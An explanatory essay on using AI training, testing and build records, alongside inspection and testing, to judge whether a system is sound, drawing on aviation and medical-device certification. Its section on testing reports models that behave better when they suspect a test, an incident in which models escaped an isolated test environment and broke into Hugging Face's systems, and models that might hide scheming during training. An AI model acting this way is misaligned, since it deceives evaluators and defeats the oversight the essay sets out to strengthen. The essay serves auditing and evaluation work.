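# Access to AI training, testing and build records as a basis for agreeing that a system is sound

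## What are the training, testing and build records of an AI system?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train them by running a learning procedure over very large quantities of data. The work takes months and leaves extensive records, including datasets, settings, saved versions, test results, logs and decisions. Outsiders see little of this material, so regulators and customers who want to know whether a system is safe to use mostly have to try it out or take the developer's word.

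The training record consists of the data, reward signals, settings and intermediate versions that produced the model. The testing record covers what the developer tested, on which version, by what method and with what result, including failed and discarded tests. The build record is the project's history, including code versions, run logs, decisions, approvals and incidents.

Training, testing and build records overlap. A log of a training run, for example, belongs to the build record, though most of its numbers describe training. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracing where the parts of a machine-learning system came from, uses the single term "artifacts" for the training dataset, the algorithm, the software framework, the configuration and metadata such as the licence. The term suits things a developer can store as files, but less obviously covers a decision to skip a test.

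### From raw data to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers begin by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet. They delete duplicates and filter out what they do not want the model to learn from. Filtering can affect the finished model's abilities. For example, removing the right documents can keep it from learning about biological threats. The training record includes the dataset, the list of its sources and the filter rules. Any written reasons for choosing a filter go into the build record.

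Pretraining comes next. A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training procedure feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The procedure then calculates the loss, which measures how far off the prediction was. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of text. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

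During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. *SwaFlow* (2026), a release of experimental language models for research, for example, contains 386 saved training states, one for every 40 billion tokens and, where the researchers compared alternative branches, one for every 20 billion. It also contains the order in which the training run used the data. Anyone can therefore regenerate the data for any single step, or restart training from a saved state to observe the result. The public record is still less complete than the private one, because the researchers saved more states than they released.

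Many developers now add a phase called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data such as code and mathematics. The paper treats training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights produced by the earlier ones. A record of the last phase alone therefore covers only part of the model's training, and often very little of the data.

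Post-training turns the result into something people can use. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which training continues on example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, explains that only the assistant's replies count towards the loss, so the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users say. In preference tuning, developers supply pairs of answers and push the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the grader rewarded is one of the more informative parts of the training record.

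The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a whole pipeline of this kind. The developers pretrained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens, mid-trained it on about 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning material, and then extended it to handle longer documents. Next came supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers released a checkpoint from every stage, with the settings and the data mixture.

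*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open language model, describes a mid-training run of about seven days on 64 chips. The run took close to 25,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of 32,768 tokens, and used about 12,000 chip-hours. The loss fell from around 0.82 to 0.74. If that is the usual kind of loss, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token rose from about 44 to 48 per cent. 25,000 steps of that size come to about 105 billion tokens, which is consistent with the target of roughly 100 billion. This consistency is some evidence that the log is real, although an invented log could be consistent too. The figures can't be used to work out how the model would treat a user.

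Decisions made during a build are harder to trace. After a preview version, the *Agaram 2.5B* team tried to repair the model with further training, then restarted twice from the pretrained base, and finally released the model as it stood at step 700 of one of the restarts. A user can learn about the abandoned attempts only from the build record, not from the released weights.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them, so a test result means little without the exact version of the model that produced it. A good score from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, comes with the evaluation software and checkpoints from the successive stages of post-training, so outsiders can run the same tests on different versions of the model.

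Before anyone relies on a model, developers build it into a system with instructions, filters, tools and perhaps web access. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. Staff may use a system well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company confines models to sealed-off environments. While staff use them, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it guards against misuse at scale. Use inside a company produces monitoring logs, incident reports and decisions about what the model may access, most of which belong to the build record. Developers continue to make updates after release, and each one makes earlier test results a little more out of date.

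Nearly all the detailed examples above come from open projects, which publish because openness is their purpose. The biggest commercial developers publish far less. Bengio and colleagues observe that these developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up and how their models did in internal tests. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data.

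### Why developers are surprised

You can learn what an ordinary program does by reading its code, but the code used to train a model reveals very little about how the model will behave. It sets out the learning procedure, and much the same procedure can produce models that behave very differently. The behaviour depends on the weights, billions or trillions of numbers that no one wrote by hand, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

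Developers are in this position too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

A harmless case from OpenAI shows how this happens. The company's models had started to use goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT, although nobody had asked for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" style made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Staff then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with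 outputs from the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, which the company had designed to encourage the nerdy style, tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined.

The habit had also spread to answers outside that style, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many more mentions of goblins. Training a model on its own earlier outputs can reinforce such a habit. GPT-5.5 began training before the company found the cause, and staff noticed the habit as soon as they started testing the model.

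People noticed the problem by using the model and explained it from the training record. Reading the learning code would not have helped them do either. OpenAI had access to the record throughout, but months still passed between the first clear sign of the problem and the explanation.

### Sound for what use, and at what risk?

A system is sound if it is fit for a stated use and the risk of serious failure in that use stays below a stated level. No one can judge whether a system is sound without knowing both the use and the level.

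A person could reasonably approve an AI model for one use and refuse it for another, even though the weights are identical. Suppose one company has a model draft press releases, which an editor reads before they go out, and another gives the same model a password and lets it change hospital records overnight. The editor might spend a few minutes dealing with an invented fact in a press release, but one in a hospital record could seriously harm a patient.

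The level of risk matters just as much. If a system fails seriously once in 100,000 conversations, an archive that asks it 200 questions a day would have such a failure about once in 500 days, while a public service with ten million conversations a day would have a hundred every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what counts as serious and who gets hurt, which can't be settled by measuring the model.

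Companies often leave their tolerance for risk implicit in their policies. Some describe it in terms of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues explain as the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If older models already help novices with a dangerous task, a new model that helps just as much adds no marginal risk, but it could still exceed a fixed limit. Two people who use "safe" in these two senses can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

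A safety case includes both conditions, since it is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". That context can be training itself as well as the use of a finished product. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

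Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, so the stated level will often be a description in words rather than a number. Stating it is still useful, because people who have named the use and the level can at least find out whether they disagree about the system or about how much risk to accept.

### Inspecting a system, testing it and knowing its history

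People who want to judge an AI system can examine its internals, try it out or read the records of how it was built, trained and tested, much as a buyer of a used car can open the bonnet, take the car for a drive or read the service history.

Testing needs only black-box access, which means that the tester can send queries to the model and see its responses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, argues that auditors should have at least this level of access because it yields evidence about the actual system. However, a test covers only what somebody thought to try.

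To look under the bonnet an evaluator needs white-box access, to the weights and to the model's internal activity as it works. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that this allows stronger attacks on the model, more thorough interpretation and further training as a form of probe. Reading what one finds is the hard part. Current techniques for explaining a model's inner workings rest on large simplifications and can mislead people who use them carelessly. (Usage varies: the 2024 discussion of auditing evidence also counts the source code and the training procedure as white-box access. It is clearer to keep them apart, since the weights are the model itself and the procedure belongs to its history.)

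Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training, testing and build records, which include the developer's methods, code, documentation and data, details of deployment, and the findings of internal tests. Auditors can use these records to examine how the developer worked and to design better-targeted tests. For example, an auditor who knows that a reward signal favoured a certain style knows where to start looking for side effects. In practice, this access overlaps with access for testing a model or inspecting its internals, because a checkpoint is part of the training record and anyone who holds one can do both.

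In principle, the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which would be a very good check. But a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so hardly any outsider could repeat the work. Auditors would have to use records for some of the checking that scientists in other fields do by replication.

It is unclear whether these records can show that an AI system is sound. They are only indirect evidence about the system, and a carefully documented project can still produce a bad model. In the goblin case, OpenAI's own researchers did not foresee what their rewards would teach the model, so an outsider with the same files might have done no better. But the researchers did find the cause when they looked for it, and they could hardly have identified the faulty reward signal by chatting with the finished model. The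 open questions are how much a system's history adds to inspection and testing, and whether it adds enough for people who distrust one another to agree that the system is sound.

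## Why is testing the finished system not enough?

The obvious way to find out how often a system fails is to use it many times and count the failures. One serious failure may be enough to reject the system. Approving it is harder, because a system that passes every test might still fail too rarely for the tests to reveal the problem.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a system fails with the same probability, p, every time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

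(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below 5 per cent. If the risk were higher, a run of 60 operations without a death would happen less than one time in 20.

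To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. To have a good chance of passing, the system must be much more reliable than the target. A system that fails exactly once in a million uses has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3 million tests, and one that is ten times as reliable has about one chance in four of failing at least once.

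Some targets are far stricter. For one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, the test would take about 340 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give this target as the most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft. They calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

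Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even harder case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run without failure for some period, even a billion hours, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing.

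Repairs don't solve this problem. A repair may introduce a new fault, so the tester cannot simply continue the old version's count. The faults that cause errors most often also tend to turn up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

### Why AI makes the problem harder

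Some AI targets look achievable by comparison. A chatbot can answer 3 million questions in parallel, and a popular service has more conversations than that every day. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that cheap computing also lets engineers simulate very long test runs of ordinary software, but that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of marking the results are trustworthy. A person or program has to decide whether each of the chatbot's 3 million answers was a serious failure. If the marker catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

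The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Engineers know roughly what inputs a flight-control system will receive, but people ask a general-purpose AI model about almost anything, in any language, and connect it to tools that its developer has never seen. They also change what they ask as they learn what it can do. A test set written before release is therefore a guess at how people will use the model, and rewording one question a thousand times doesn't make the tests independent.

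A tester cannot make up for this by choosing especially hard cases. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no such continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress. For example, a model may solve a difficult legal problem and then invent a date in a simple letter.

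Some people will also try to make the system fail. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent. Random tests would almost never find that prompt, and the average failure rate would look excellent. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. The rule of three only limits the average failure rate, so it is of little use against someone searching for the worst case.

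### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a brake pad, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, may lead it to behave differently during tests than in real use. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that tests can remain informative about real use only if their designers allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They suggest using game theory to find weak points in the conclusions people draw from test results.

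Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how suspicion of being tested affects o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers edited that reasoning and counted how often o3 took covert actions in staged situations. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports these figures. The situations were artificial, so the percentages can't be read as rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use, but they do show that suspicion of a test changed what o3 did. The tests still caught plenty of misbehaviour, though they understated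 how often it occurred.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos Preview using probes, which detect particular patterns in a model's internal activity, and a tool that turns that activity into words. It found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for spoken awareness. Later, using another tool that describes internal activity, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16 per cent of cases where the model had never mentioned a test. These tools can give wrong readings, so the numbers are not exact. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat, which suggests that the patterns affect behaviour.

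The problem has become more awkward as models' test results have improved. In September 2026 Apollo Research reported on three days of testing GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, Astra also said that it might be in a test. According to *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's summary of its tests, this awareness and the short testing period meant that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

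Apollo had the same difficulty in October with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which misbehaved much less than its predecessors and mentioned tests much more often. When asked whether it was being evaluated, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

Both models may well have improved, since a model can notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. But when a model suspects a test, its good behaviour could reflect either real improvement or the suspicion itself. Suppose that a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other half count, so the rule of three gives 6/n instead of 3/n. A tester who knew the proportion could compensate by running twice as many tests. When the model doesn't reveal its suspicions, nobody knows the proportion, and the tests it recognises may well be the important ones, because a perfect chance to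 cheat tends to look staged. If the model recognises all of them, more tests of the same kind add no information about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

### Harm before the final version exists

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final checkpoint, or something close to it, shortly before release. In January 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this is too late for several serious risks. The essay compares pre-release testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger from those products is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public earlier, while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it in secret, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging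 research or copying its weights elsewhere.

METR still thinks pre-release testing is probably necessary, since it can prevent many harms by outside users. It also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before staff use a model widely, and to have better security, internal monitoring and more openness about their procedures. Training is also harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a product, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

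During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published that September, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like this one, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as well as on the model, including whether monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do when they see something worrying. Evaluators cannot learn about these procedures by sending prompts to a finished model. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, and it announced a pilot at OpenAI in November.

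Even thorough testing of the final checkpoint may miss evidence that existed only earlier in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that secretly pursues its own goals. Evaluators would miss the problem if the model misbehaved only when it could get away with it and they could not follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might have been worse at hiding its misbehavior, or its reasoning might have been easier to follow, so the warning signs could have appeared halfway through training and disappeared by the end.

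The developer's own repairs can also remove warning signs. Staff who see alarming reasoning during training may add data that teaches the model to produce nicer reasoning, and then continue training. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the developer has in effect selected a model for passing its checks, so passing them is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Evaluators can account for these repairs only if they know about them.

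Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It acknowledges that a model might hide its aims from the start, in which case earlier checkpoints would not help either. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. The point about repairs seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on a model that schemes.

### Judging the work as well as the product

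Aviation regulators encountered the limits of testing decades ago, and they look at how the maker developed the software as well as how it performs in tests. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels by how bad a failure would be. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, report that Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while Level B has 69, Level C 62 and Level D 26. To meet these objectives, developers examine the requirements, the design and the code, and show that they can trace each part to the others.

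It is not obvious why such paperwork should make an aircraft safer. By the time of certification, reviewers don't expect to find faults, and if they did find some they would doubt the whole development process. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the work gives regulators confidence that the software contains no serious faults at all. Let q be the probability that this is true, and let f be the chance of failure on each flight if it is false. The probability of n flights without a failure is then:

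q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. If the regulator has good grounds for setting q at 0.99, the chance that the software never fails is at least 99 per cent, however many flights there are. Tests alone could not give nearly this much assurance. By the rule of three, a thousand test flights without a failure would show only that the software fails on fewer than about 3 flights in 1,000, while aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by 2014.

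Flight experience then accounts for the possibility that q was too optimistic. Regulators need enough evidence for the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass safely, the record supports the next six months with a larger one. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory of why certification works and proposed experiments to check it, but they did not have results.

The argument carries over to AI only in part. A staged release, first to staff and then to a few customers, resembles the slow growth of an aircraft fleet. But an airline flies much the same software for years, while AI developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement makes the earlier record weaker evidence about the current model. Nobody could seriously claim a 99 per cent probability that a large language model is free of faults. The theory requires only that the system has no faults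 that could cause the particular serious failure in question, so a narrower claim might be enough, for instance that a model has no tendency to sabotage the code it writes, though it is unclear how anyone would estimate the probability of that.

Makers of medical devices face a similar demand. For decades, US rules required them to keep a design history file for each type of device, containing or pointing to the records showing that they had followed the approved design plan. These records cover what the device must do, the resulting design, the reviews, the tests against the specification and against users' needs, and every later change. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask to see them. Since February 2026 the rules have followed an international standard, ISO 13485, in which the file is called a "design and development file".

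One reason the FDA wanted such records was that design errors were behind many recalls. In 1990 it reported that they accounted for about 44 per cent of the quality problems that led to voluntary recalls over a six-year period. If the drawings for a pacemaker are wrong, a factory can check that every unit matches them and still ship thousands of dangerous ones.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this kind of evidence can fail. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software did what its specification required, but the specification was flawed, and Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

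Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the outcome catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Several of them knew about the result, but the committee found no sign that it had reached the FAA.

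Delegation was reasonable in principle, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became very safe. AI developers also know their systems better than outsiders do, as Apollo Research accepts. But the people who knew about the ten seconds worked for a company that wanted the aircraft certified quickly and without expensive pilot training. Even complete records would have given little protection if those employees were the only ones who read the unfavourable parts.

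### A good process can still produce a bad product

Even with honest and independent reviewers, one objection to judging a system by how its makers worked is that people can follow every rule and still build something dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that following standards that prescribe more good practices as the risk rises does not guarantee an ultra-reliable system, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it improves the chances. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still could not agree on what following it entitled them to claim about a system's reliability.

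Their earlier paper roughly quantifies the difficulty. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, which is far from one failure in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how alike two software projects are. An AI developer that changes its data, its rewards and the size of its model at once can't assume much resemblance.

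Statistics gathered during development have not made up for the limits of testing either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from figures such as the rate at which a team finds defects, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Experiments on one popular technique were more encouraging. Separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that one program would be right where another was wrong. This improved reliability, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently, because inputs that were hard for one team tended to be hard for the others.

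Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a good record for the method followed by a long clean test justifies modestly more confidence than either alone, but still falls well short of the strictest targets. A regulator can then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence or set a less demanding target for its early years. Littlewood and Strigini think the last option is a political decision about acceptable risk and that officials should present it as one.

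Process evidence is more useful for finding reasons to doubt a system than for proving it reliable. A regulator who learned that a test pilot had needed ten seconds could have asked Boeing to reconsider without first calculating a failure rate. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a developer trained a model on its own safety tests knows to disregard those scores.

Some of the evidence is missing because nobody collected it. Mathematical proofs about programs have been in use for decades, but when Littlewood and Strigini looked back in 2011, no one was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They wanted the industry to pool what it learned about its methods and to find ways around the commercial incentives for secrecy. AI developers have similar incentives, and as long as they keep their failed runs and abandoned fixes to themselves, outsiders are unlikely to learn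 which ways of training a model tend to go wrong.

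## What would a full development record contain?

Most published documentation of AI systems consists of summaries. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Its creators would answer a set list of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards in 2019. These are short documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Leading AI companies now tend to publish longer documents of this kind, often called system cards, when they release a model.

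*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes model cards and similar documents as snapshots, which staff often compile by hand from internal notes and dashboards. By the time of release, the staff know how the project turned out. Suppose a team tries four ways to stop a model from giving dangerous advice, and only the fourth works. A model card that describes only the fourth can be accurate, but its readers won't learn that the other three failed, or that the fourth may have passed partly by luck. A log entry written on the day of each attempt could also include what the team expected to happen, which is hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards.

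Logs are long and hard to read, and busy people leave things out of them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional in a fast-moving industry. Most readers will prefer the summary, but an auditor needs the log to check that the summary is accurate.

Two proposals from January 2026 suggest what a fuller record might include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 kinds of access that a company could give an auditor, from model weights to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. Ojewale and colleagues propose a format for logging events as they happen. Neither is a complete inventory; the list of access types, for example, has no separate entry for the reward signals used to train a model.

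### The training record

Data sources are the best guide to what pretraining could have taught a model. A useful entry gives the origin, collection date and method, licence and exact version used in training for each part of the dataset. Ojewale and colleagues ask for roughly this level of detail, while Brundage and colleagues list only summaries of the training data. A summary such as "public web pages and licensed books" would not help someone find out whether the model was trained on a particular laboratory manual.

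The record should include each filter's rules, how much it removed, and samples of what it deleted and what it let through. The rules show an auditor what the developer tried to keep out, but the auditor needs the amounts and samples to check whether it succeeded. For example, a filter for dangerous biology might be a list of English words that misses the same material in Chinese and deletes half a medical textbook.

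The mixture, meaning the share of training that came from each source, shows how heavily the model relied on each one. If a source makes up 1 per cent of a run of 18 trillion tokens, it supplies 180 billion of them. If the source contains only 30 billion tokens, the model is trained on all of it six times and is more likely to memorise it. Mixtures can also change partway through. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) plots the loss over a whole 18-trillion-token run by Marin, an open project that trains language models in public. Dashed lines on the chart mark one update to the data mixture, a later switch to a second phase and two increases in the length of text the model could handle. The data record for such a model therefore has to show when each mixture was used.

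Some of the data may be synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. The record should name that model and include the prompts and the rules for choosing among its outputs, because a model can pick up habits from the text it is trained on. For example, the habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models spread partly through training on earlier outputs.

For reinforcement learning, an auditor wants to know what behaviour earned a high score, which may differ from what the developer meant to reward. The record needs the tasks, the tools available to the model, and every version of each grader with the dates it was in use. It also needs samples of the model's answers with their scores, because people can read a grader's instructions many times and still miss a loophole the model has found. If a grader is a trained model, the record also needs its training data.

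The developer may not hold all of this record. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), an account of Marin's work, notes that very little good reinforcement-learning data is public and that some laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers. A developer that buys such data may not know how the seller made it, and may have no right to show it to anyone else.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of deception. How much evaluators can rely on it depends on whether the developer trained the reasoning itself, since a model trained to produce better-looking reasoning may still cheat but no longer mention it.

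The record should cover each stage of training and say which graders could see the model's reasoning, and from which step onwards. A yes-or-no answer about whether the reasoning was trained directly would leave out too much. The developer may have scored the reasoning in one run and not in another, or fine-tuned the model on reasoning that staff had tidied up first, and a grader may have seen the reasoning by mistake. Even a grader that sees only final answers can influence the reasoning indirectly, so a record showing no direct training on the reasoning removes one obvious reason for doubt but does not establish that the reasoning can be trusted.

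Finally, checkpoints let people work out when a behaviour appeared. If a model starts to flatter users between step 6,000 and step 7,000, an auditor can look for whatever changed in that interval. The weights are enough for such tests, but continuing the run exactly as before also requires the rest of the training state, such as the training procedure's running averages and its position in the data.

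Storage limits how much of the record a developer can keep. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 535 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, and the full training state takes up several times more. A developer will have to delete some checkpoints but can keep a list of them, which takes up almost no space.

### The testing record

Standards for reporting tests are more developed than those for the other records. The AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, works on shared methods for testing advanced AI. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, members agree that testers should state the purpose of a test before they run it, describe each test separately and, in principle, give enough detail for others to repeat it. They have not agreed on how flexible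 a standard report template should be.

The most basic item is a record of the exact version tested, including the checkpoint, the system's instructions, its safety filters and settings such as how much randomness it uses in choosing words. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the version that customers will get from versions with few safeguards. Both are useful to test, for different purposes. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will do badly on a test of chemical weapons knowledge even if it could answer the questions, so the low score is little guide to what would happen if someone got round the refusals. Precise labels also let outsiders repeat old tests. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model with an auditable training run, repeated a test of a rival model and matched the published score exactly.

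A score also depends on the prompts, the tools and the marking. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks testers who use a language model as the judge to report its version, its prompt and how much people checked its marks. Without these details, readers could mistake a change of judge for an improvement in the model being tested.

A model may get a low score because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't try hard enough to make it succeed. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A report that gives only the 5 per cent figure could mislead people about the danger. The record should therefore include the number of attempts, the time and money spent, the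 prompts that testers tried and any extra training they gave the model. The network's members agree that reports should describe the elicitation for each test.

Training data can overlap with the test, which is another reason to keep the records of both together. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained small models on web data and deliberately mixed in copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Even a single copy pushed the loss below the lowest level that they estimated any amount of training on clean data could reach. Training for longer on fresh data reduced the effect. The largest of these models had 344 million weights, so the effect may differ in size in today's leading models, but developers can't assume that a single copy is harmless.

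Overlap between training data and test material is hard to find. A developer can search for exact copies or for "canary strings", unusual markers that test writers insert into their files, but neither search will reliably find reworded questions or new exercises generated from the old ones. The record should include what the developer searched for and how many matches it found, not just a statement that the data was clean.

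Discarded results matter because a developer can inflate a score by reporting only the best of several. AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89. Suppose a developer gives such a test to ten checkpoints that would all score 83 per cent in the long run. By luck alone, the best of the ten will typically score about 89. If the developer publishes only that result, it will be correctly reported but misleading, and no confidence interval calculated from it will correct for the selection. An auditor needs the other nine results, records of tests that crashed or that staff stopped early, and the reasons staff gave for leaving any of these out.

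Some of the record should stay private. AAIMES Network advises testers to hold back dangerous questions, working attack methods and a large share of the test questions, so that future models cannot train on them. Testers can still describe how they made and checked the questions, and give the full details to a few trusted bodies. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer.

### The build record

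The code and settings show whether someone else could, in principle, repeat the work. They are among the easier parts of the record to keep because modern software tools save successive versions of code automatically. Problems arise when people make changes outside those tools, such as when an engineer alters a setting by hand to save a failing run.

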